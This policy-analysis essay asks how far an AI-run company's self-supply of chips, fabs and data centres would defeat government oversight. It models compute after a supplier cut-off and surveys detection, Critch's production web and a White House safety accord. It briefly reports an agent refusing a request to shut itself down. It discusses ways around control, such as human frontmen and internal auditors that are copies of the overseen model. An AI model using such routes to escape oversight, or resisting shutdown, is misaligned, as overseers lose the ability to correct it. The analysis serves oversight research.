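### Robots and hired hands

Luna hired people to do the shop's physical work because she "knew that she needed them", according to an Andon Labs post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. An AI-run chipmaker could do the same on a larger scale through building contractors and recruitment agencies, and many of its workers might hardly notice that an AI was giving the orders.

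A fab employs fewer people than most factories of its value. Overhead vehicles already carry wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and Terafab's multibillion-dollar first phase would create only 3,000 jobs. But those jobs include technicians who install and repair some of the most complicated machines ever made, and robots can't easily replace these technicians. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics, but most were arms that repeat a few movements in a fixed place.

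Humanoid robots are more flexible but have a short record. The American company Figure says that its robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for eleven months up to late 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for welding. A robot that can load parts is still far from being able to find a fault inside a lithography machine. Petersson's guesses also suggest that messy physical work will take longer. He told Fortune that AI was ready to run vending machines and might run something like Walmart in two years and health care in five, but he gave no figure for chip factories.

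*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that physical work could become much faster in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year even with today's physical technology. Finally, very small machines might copy themselves within days or weeks.

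The first stage looks the most plausible because a version of it already exists in Andon Labs' shop and café, though without any gain in productivity so far. The annual doubling is much further from present experience, since the world's stock of industrial robots grew by about 9 per cent in 2024, a rate that would double it in eight years. Forethought would reply that growth would accelerate once AI took over the design and management of robot factories, which it has not yet done. That may be right, but robots need chips, and their motors usually need rare-earth magnets. A company that relied on robots to escape the chip chokepoint would first have to obtain chips for those robots despite it, or build up a large stock of robots while suppliers were still willing to sell.

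In the near term, an AI-run chipmaker would depend on human workers, who matter to oversight because they can resign, strike, or tell inspectors what the factory makes and how many machines it has. A government that could no longer track a company's purchases could still protect employees who reported wrongdoing.

### Finishing in time

Some kinds of integration can happen faster than a government can respond. xAI had built Colossus and run its gas turbines for about a year before the county issued a permit. An AI-run company could probably move into its own data centre before a regulator decided whether to object.

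Building a fab takes much longer. Even if AI cut the three and a half years that TSMC needed in Arizona to eighteen months, the company would spend those months waiting for ASML and other toolmakers to deliver. Any government with authority over those toolmakers could stop the project by blocking a delivery, after the company had spent billions on a building it could not use. If the company still rented the computers that its AI managers ran on, the cloud provider could stop the project much sooner.

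Governments may not want to stop an AI-run company from making its own chips. Texas is subsidising Terafab, and it would presumably welcome a similar investment from a company whose executives had handed most of their decisions to AI. That handover might have no obvious date, because managers could accept the AI's advice on purchasing one year and on hiring the next, until they approved everything it proposed. SpaceX's Macrohard project already aims to create a software company run entirely by AI.

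The AI-run company most likely to finish a fab is probably one that nobody thinks of stopping, because it is profitable, employs thousands of people and obeys the law. Speed matters much less for such a company, since it can spend five years building with willing suppliers. The danger for oversight is that a government may not realize it needs to control the company until the chipmaking machines are installed.

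### The production web

An AI-run company might not need its own fab if the companies that owned fabs were also run by AI. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, called this possibility the "production web" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies that let the software decide grow faster than those that don't, so automated management spreads from one industry to the next. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing then find they do best by trading mainly with one another.

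No single company in the web plans to escape human control. Directors find it increasingly hard to understand what their companies are doing, but profits are high and any company that slows down loses business to the others. In Critch's version, the web eventually uses up things people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. He argues that fixing one company would not help much, because a competitor would take its place.

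The main economic weakness of a single integrated company is that it may not need enough chips to keep a fab full. In a web of specialized companies, a foundry could still fill its lines with orders from many customers, and each company could keep doing what it does best. AI-run industry therefore seems more likely to develop as a web than as one company that makes everything from wafers to software.

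A web of AI-run companies would be easier to oversee in one way, because trade between them would leave invoices, contracts and delivery records. A government could still order an AI-run foundry to stop serving an AI-run customer, just as it can order TSMC today. But if much of the economy depended on the web, cutting off one important member could stop production at hundreds of others, and officials might hesitate for the same reason they hesitate to close a large bank.

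The AI systems in the web might also fail together. Anthropic warned after its first shop experiment that agents built on similar models could fail for similar reasons and set off further failures. In a small and harmless example, Anthropic's AI chief executive had the same weaknesses as its AI shopkeeper. A few developers supply most of the leading models, so companies that looked independent could easily have managers with the same faults.

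Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected to Critch's story. He argued that AI managers who really served their shareholders would not let them run out of food and water. On this view, AI that does not do what its owners want causes the disaster, and the web of companies only spreads the damage. The objection is a good one against the story's extreme ending. It is less convincing against the milder claim that competition could make companies very hard to supervise, because shareholders often want higher profits more than they want an explanation of them.

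### Owners, laws and human directors

Many people expect ordinary law and human owners to keep AI-run companies under control. The experiments so far support this view, since Anthropic's staff took back the chief executive's job and Andon Labs reviewed Luna's decision to dismiss a worker. Lichtenberg reports that an Andon Labs agent refused when a Fortune employee asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. This is weak evidence against the view, because a human shopkeeper would also refuse a customer's request to close the shop. A request from the owner would be a better test.

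*Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history of automated companies, shows how laws could remain in place but become less effective in practice. In this history, nearly every country still requires a human board of directors, regulators break up the largest companies, and new laws make suppliers of management software liable when their software helps a company break the law. But the human directors increasingly leave their work to AI.

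In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) argues that regulation assumes officials can identify who makes a decision, compel that person to obey, and do so within a known jurisdiction. An AI-run trading firm with anonymous owners and servers in several countries could undermine all three assumptions. A chipmaker is much easier to pin down because it has a factory at a fixed address, several thousand employees and a power connection. Its jurisdiction is clear, and officials always have something to inspect or seize. But the company might no longer have a person who understands its decisions well enough to explain them to officials.

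In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggests that people start with the question in his title, because he thinks they talk past each other on this subject by picturing different kinds of AI. He lists five reasons people give for answering no. One is that large language models will never match the best founders, and he replies that the question is about AI in general. Another is that no AI ever will. He thinks people who say this have not taken powerful AI seriously, since human brains prove that such abilities are physically possible. A third is that AI will only equal humans, and he thinks people who say this do not really believe that skill matters in business.

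His other two replies are about control. If laws banned AI from running companies, he expects a "human frontman" to sign the papers while AI made the decisions. Even if most founders preferred to stay in charge and only take advice from AI, one person could still start 100,000 AI-run companies at once.

Byrnes's account explains why Mona's losses persuade some people and not others. The café's excessive glove orders are good evidence about the models of 2026, but Byrnes is asking what will happen eventually. He is less convincing when he calls laws against AI-run companies "trivial to work around". A director who signs everything can still go to prison, and so has a reason to ask what the company is buying. A law could also require that director to be able to explain the company's large purchases of chips and chipmaking machines. Those purchases are few enough for one person to check, even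 if the company makes most of its other decisions too quickly for anyone to follow.

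## How much integration would defeat each control

A company could escape oversight to three degrees: staying unseen, continuing to operate after a cut-off, and growing after one. The table compares the main cases of self-supply against these degrees, from the data centre to the whole supply chain.

| Layer | Who took it over | Time taken | What they replaced | What they still bought | Grade of escape |
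|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | xAI (Colossus) | 122 days | Rented cloud | Chips, servers, gas | Could continue without a cloud provider |
| Chip design | Google (TPU) | About 3 years | Nvidia, for its own models | Manufacturing, memory, packaging | Could grow without Nvidia but not without TSMC |
| Fab | SpaceX and Tesla (Terafab) | At least 2½ years planned | Nothing yet | Nearly everything | None yet |
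| Foundry supply | Huawei, through SMIC | Almost 3 years | TSMC | Foreign memory, and chips made on foreign machines | Continued, then grew, but far behind Nvidia |
| Lithography | China | 24 years so far | Some machines for older chips | ASML's machines | None for advanced chips |
| Hydrogen fluoride | South Korea | About 18 months | Most Japanese supplies | Raw acid from China | Could probably have grown, but no full cut-off came |
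| Rare earths | Japan | 16 years so far | About a third of Chinese supplies | Most heavy rare earths | Continues, partly on stocks |
| Supercomputers | India (PARAM) | 3 years | An American supercomputer | British processors | Grew, because processors were still on sale |
| Whole chain | East Germany | 12 years | Most steps | Western chipmaking machines | Continued, at very high cost |

Every organisation in the table was detected, but one that stayed hidden would not appear there. Building takes much longer towards the top of the supply chain, from four months for a data centre to decades for lithography. None of the organisations that were refused supplies went on to grow by making everything themselves. Huawei and India's computer builders each found another seller.

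### The scarcest input sets the output

A company that wants to grow after a cut-off needs every input for its chips at once, so its output depends on whichever input is scarcest. Let Qᵢ be the yearly supply of input i beyond the regulator's reach, whether the company makes it or buys it from a willing seller. Let aᵢ be the amount that one accelerator (a finished AI chip with its memory) needs. The number of accelerators the company can make in a year is then

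U = min(Qᵢ / aᵢ)

If an AI-run company has enough processors for 1,000,000 accelerators, packaging for 500,000 and memory for 200,000, it can make only 200,000 before it runs out of memory. A second processor fab would double its supply of processors but would not increase its output.

A government can therefore limit how many accelerators the company makes by controlling only the scarcest input. In the example, it could lose all control of processors and the company would still make no more accelerators. But officials have to know which input is scarcest, and that keeps changing.

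In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. A newcomer with enough money could have outbid phone makers for processor wafers, but hardly any memory was left to buy. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit from late 2024 to early 2025, and memory as the main limit since then and probably through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Advanced processors should also become scarcer as Nvidia's next chips move to a 3-nanometre process. A company that started building a packaging plant during the packaging shortage might well have finished it after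 memory had become the main limit.

Market shortages are only a rough guide to Qᵢ, because they reflect what runs short when everyone is allowed to buy. After a cut-off, a buyer can get only as much of each input as the remaining sellers can supply. China is the best example. Based on the capacity and yield figures given earlier, SMIC's advanced fabs could have made processors for about 12 million of Huawei's two-die chips in 2026 if they had made nothing else. But the HBM that analysts expected from China's main memory maker was enough for at most 300,000 of those chips.

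Engineers can also change aᵢ, as Huawei did when it designed half of its 2026 output to use no HBM. If a government controls only one input, engineers can defeat the control by finding a way to design around that input, so it is sensible to control a second one as well.

### Two years after a cut-off

Now suppose that every supplier stops serving a company that holds 1 per cent of the world's AI compute. Each year it loses a share d of its chips, the world's stock grows by a factor g, and algorithms become r times as efficient. After t years, its share of world compute is

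1% × ((1 − d) / g)^t

and the work it can do, as a multiple of what it could do at the start, is

((1 − d) × r)^t

A company that starts with 1 per cent of the world's chips and loses 10 per cent of them a year, without replacing them, would have 81 per cent of them left after two years. If the world's stock grows 2.3-fold a year, the company's share would fall to about 0.15 per cent. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, it could do about 7.3 times as much work as at the start.

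These rates are round numbers, and current estimates differ somewhat. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, in a finding from November 2026, that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI also found that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. An estimate of 2.6-fold a year therefore seems reasonable.

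Chip losses are harder to estimate. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs, 148 processor faults and 72 memory faults interrupted training in 54 days, according to figures Lockwood reproduces. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the chips would develop a fault in a year. Some probably worked again after a restart, so permanent losses may be lower. Goedecke passes on an anonymous claim that a university cluster lost under 20 per cent of its GPUs in six years, which would be less than 4 per cent a year. He also found no evidence that the Summit supercomputer had to replace its 27,000 GPUs between 2018 and 2024. But Shilov reported an unnamed Google architect's estimate that data-centre GPUs last only one to three years. Epoch AI considers a lifespan of three to six years typical.

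The operators of most of these clusters could presumably get repairs from the manufacturer, but a company that had been cut off could not. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed vendor repair. At 5 per cent a month with no repairs, the company would have 29 per cent of its chips left after two years. That is close to a worst case, since its own staff could fix some faults and take parts from broken servers.

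The estimates of algorithmic progress vary most. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model at a given level of performance about threefold each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. This is probably the most relevant measure for an AI-run company, because its staff are models that it has to keep running. For training, Epoch AI reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure partly by giving subjective weights to different levels of capability.

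The table shows the company's position after two years. Each row below the second changes one of the current estimates.

| Assumptions | Chips kept | Share of world compute | Work it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers, as above | 81% | 0.15% | 7.3 times the start |
| Current estimates: 9% lost, 2.6-fold growth, threefold algorithms | 83% | 0.12% | 7.5 times |
| 5% of chips lost every month | 29% | 0.04% | 2.6 times |
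| World growth slows to 1.5-fold | 83% | 0.37% | 7.5 times |
| Tenfold algorithms | 83% | 0.12% | 83 times |
| No better algorithms | 83% | 0.12% | 0.8 times |

MIRI's sixtyfold rate would raise the last column to about 3,000, which mainly shows how uncertain the absolute figure is. The share of world compute is more certain because it does not depend on algorithms.

### Relative standing and absolute capability

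Nearly all of the fall in the company's share comes from growth in everyone else's compute. Even if none of its chips failed, its share would drop to 0.15 per cent. It would fall further behind the leading developers. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and at that pace the company's compute would shrink to about a twentieth of its former size relative to OpenAI's. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, the owner of today's largest site would have less than a tenth of the record capacity two years later.

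Growth this fast may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their compute for long without dramatic changes in the economy. A company would be better off after a cut-off if growth were slower (see the 1.5-fold row).

In absolute terms the company would probably become more capable. Algorithms would have to improve by only about 10 per cent a year to make up for its broken chips. At the threefold rate, the company could run about seven times as many copies of its AI managers and engineers as before, or fewer but better ones. It might not get the full benefit, because rivals keep some of their methods secret and it would have less compute for its own experiments. Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data, which chip controls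 don't restrict but which can be expensive.

Whether a cut-off is worthwhile depends on what the government fears. Suppose it fears one particular ability, and the company can so far do a tenth of the work required. If the company kept buying chips and grew as fast as the world's stock, its compute and algorithms together would improve 7.8-fold a year, and it would reach the danger point in about 13 months. After a cut-off, it would improve 2.7-fold a year and take about 27 months. At these rates, a cut-off roughly doubles the wait, whatever the size of the initial gap. It would delay the company without stopping it, though the extra time may be enough to prepare a defence.

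A cut-off works much better if the danger depends on the company's strength relative to others. For example, an AI-run company might try to break into computer systems that other AIs defend. Over two years, the defenders' compute and algorithms would improve about sixtyfold, while the company's would improve 7.5-fold.

The company could slow its relative decline by making chips, but it would need a great many. If the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 grow 2.6-fold in 2026, the world will have about 50 million, and a 1 per cent share will be half a million. To keep that share, the company would have to add about 845,000 in the first year and 2.2 million in the second. Huawei's total output for 2026 is about 880,000. If the company made 200,000 accelerators a year, as in the earlier example, and each matched an H100, it would have 0.24 per cent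 of the world's compute after two years, instead of the 0.12 per cent it would have without making chips.

A company could also run out of money before its chips wear out. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an old chip is not worth running once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output would sell for. A company that sold AI services after a cut-off would have to match its rivals' prices, and *The Price of Progress* found that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. The company's own costs would fall only about threefold. For now, the shortage of chips protects owners of old ones, since the price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. A company that used its compute only for its own work could avoid this problem if it had another source of income.

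### Finding data centres and fabs

The company in the example would still have more than 400,000 chips after two years, and they would be hard to overlook. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes them from other large buildings. Ansari adds that infrared images can reveal the data centres' heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that their power lines are also visible from space, like those of aluminium smelters.

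Detection gets much harder below 10 megawatts, and a small site can be enough to train a model. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The 10-megawatt limit also becomes less useful each year as algorithms improve. If their efficiency keeps tripling every year, two years from now a 10-megawatt site will do what takes 90 megawatts today.

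Outsiders have so far learned much more from sales records than from satellites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the data centres of only 15 per cent. This comparison understates a little what satellites can find, because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that inspectors concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. They argue that only a few companies make the chips, and that separate data centres can increasingly work together on one training run.

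*An International Agreement* uses the same fact to argue that even a classified government project will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels. If a company made its own chips, satellites could still find its large sites, but no seller would have a record of how many chips were inside.

An AI-run company's fab would be even harder to hide than its data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could make frontier AI chips in a secret fab today, because the fab would have to be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If dangerous work later needs much less compute, a smaller and simpler fab might be enough, but they expect even that fab to be easier to find than the data centres using its chips.

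Secret fabs may be the wrong thing to worry about, since SpaceX is building Terafab openly. Finding an open fab is easier than establishing how many chips leave it and where they go. Inspectors inside the fab could find out, but few plans include them. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which six would track chip production and only three would send inspectors into fabs.

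### What each step ends and what it leaves

For each layer, the table lists what a government loses if a company fully supplies itself there, and which suppliers the government can still work through. Each row assumes the company also supplies itself at the layers above.

| What the company takes over | What the government loses | What it can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Cloud billing records, customer checks, and the power to close the account | Chip sellers' records, and their refusal of new chips or repairs |
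| Chip design | The chip seller's records and refusal, and security keys that the user did not design | The foundry's and memory makers' order books and refusal |
| Fab, memory and packaging | Those order books and that power of refusal | Records, servicing and refusal by toolmakers, and refusal of materials |
| Lithography machines | ASML's count of machines, its servicing and its refusal | Other toolmakers, parts makers and materials suppliers |
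| Materials and remaining tools | The last outside suppliers | Only direct action against the company |

A cloud provider can stop a customer within days, but refusing to sell more chips takes years to have much effect, as the cut-off calculation shows. As a company integrates further, the government's remaining ways of stopping it therefore become slower, well before they run out. The main exception is refusing to service equipment, since who carries out repairs may largely explain the difference between losing 9 per cent of chips a year and 5 per cent a month.

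Partial integration gives a company less independence than its announcements may suggest. Amazon still gets help with its chips from the design firms Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Under the scarcest-input rule, the government loses control at a layer only when the company can meet all its needs there without outside firms.

Buildings, electricity, land and staff remain in every row of the table. Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centres from satellite images and public permits, and a government can demand documents that are not public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests getting information from the suppliers of a data centre's many specialised parts other than chips, and checking building designs, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. These methods would work on a company that made every chip itself. Scher and Thiergart expect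 interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective too.

A government that can no longer refuse supplies to a company could also cut off its electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the reliable last resort for a data centre under inspection, because one switch can cut the power to every chip. Company law is slower, but it lets a government demand accounts, fine the company and hold its directors responsible. All these powers require officials to act openly against a particular company, and courts may want evidence that it has broken a law, whereas officials may need much less evidence to ask Nvidia to delay a delivery.

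### Shelter from a state

A company could move under the protection of a state with its own chip industry much faster than it could build such an industry itself. No state has a complete supply chain, but China comes closest to having one outside American control, so it is the best test of how much a state's protection would help.

China has relatively little compute to offer. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including China's own chips. In the last quarter of 2025 Huawei shipped 132,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 2.96 million for Nvidia and 976,000 for Google, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has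 reached its planned 1.4 million H100 equivalents, Horinger is about as large as the first Colossus was in 2024.

State shelter might be an adequate substitute for integration if a company only wants to keep operating. With half a million chips and losses of 9 per cent, it would need about 45,000 replacements a year, or a twentieth of Huawei's 2026 output. But shelter is a poor substitute if the company wants to keep its 1 per cent of world compute, because it would then need nearly all of that output, which Huawei's other customers also want.

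The company would also depend on Chinese officials, as Huawei does, so it would escape oversight only if they chose not to use their power over it. They might leave it alone if it was useful to them, especially while China was competing with the United States. An agreement between the two countries would remove most of that protection. Scher and Thiergart note that when export controls concentrate compute in a few countries, an agreement needs fewer governments to work.

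A company can also find protection at home if American officials value its factories, jobs or military contracts too much to act against it. This would give the company most of the benefits of protection abroad, and it could keep buying chips from Nvidia.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Controls on supply weaken as a company integrates, but a duty on the company itself does not. The most prominent American attempt at such a duty is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers AI in general despite its name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026, with SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, signing for xAI.

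The Accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
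4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

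None of these commitments depends on where a company gets its chips. If Terafab made every chip that SpaceX used, the job of SpaceX's auditor wouldn't change. The auditor could also examine how models behave, which no one can learn from a foundry's order book. For a company that makes its own chips, an auditor with good access would probably be more useful to a government than any supplier's records.

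The Accord is much weaker as a way of stopping anyone. It creates no new legal requirements, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If SpaceX dismissed its auditor, nothing in the Accord could stop the company the way a refused delivery can. Ansari similarly criticises Britain's voluntary tests of AI models for assuming that developers will keep taking part and for leaving open how anyone could verify compliance if they did not.

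The four layers also do not seem to include any count of the chips a company owns or makes, so they would not replace the sales records that are lost when a company makes its own chips. They bind only the companies that signed the Accord, which do not include Amazon and Microsoft, although those two run two of the largest clouds. A new AI-run company would not have signed either, and if it ran its business on another company's model, it might not fit the Accord's description of the companies it is meant for.

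AI control would also weaken the layers of oversight inside the company. The internal team might consist of copies of the model it was supposed to check, with the same blind spots. A board committee would be independent only if its members could understand the company without relying on that model to explain it. The external auditor would be affected least, as long as its tools ran on a different model.

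The Accord leaves room for later laws, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". A law could require companies to report how many chips they own and make, and penalise any that shut out their auditors. SpaceX would have to comply whether it bought its chips from Nvidia or made them at Terafab.
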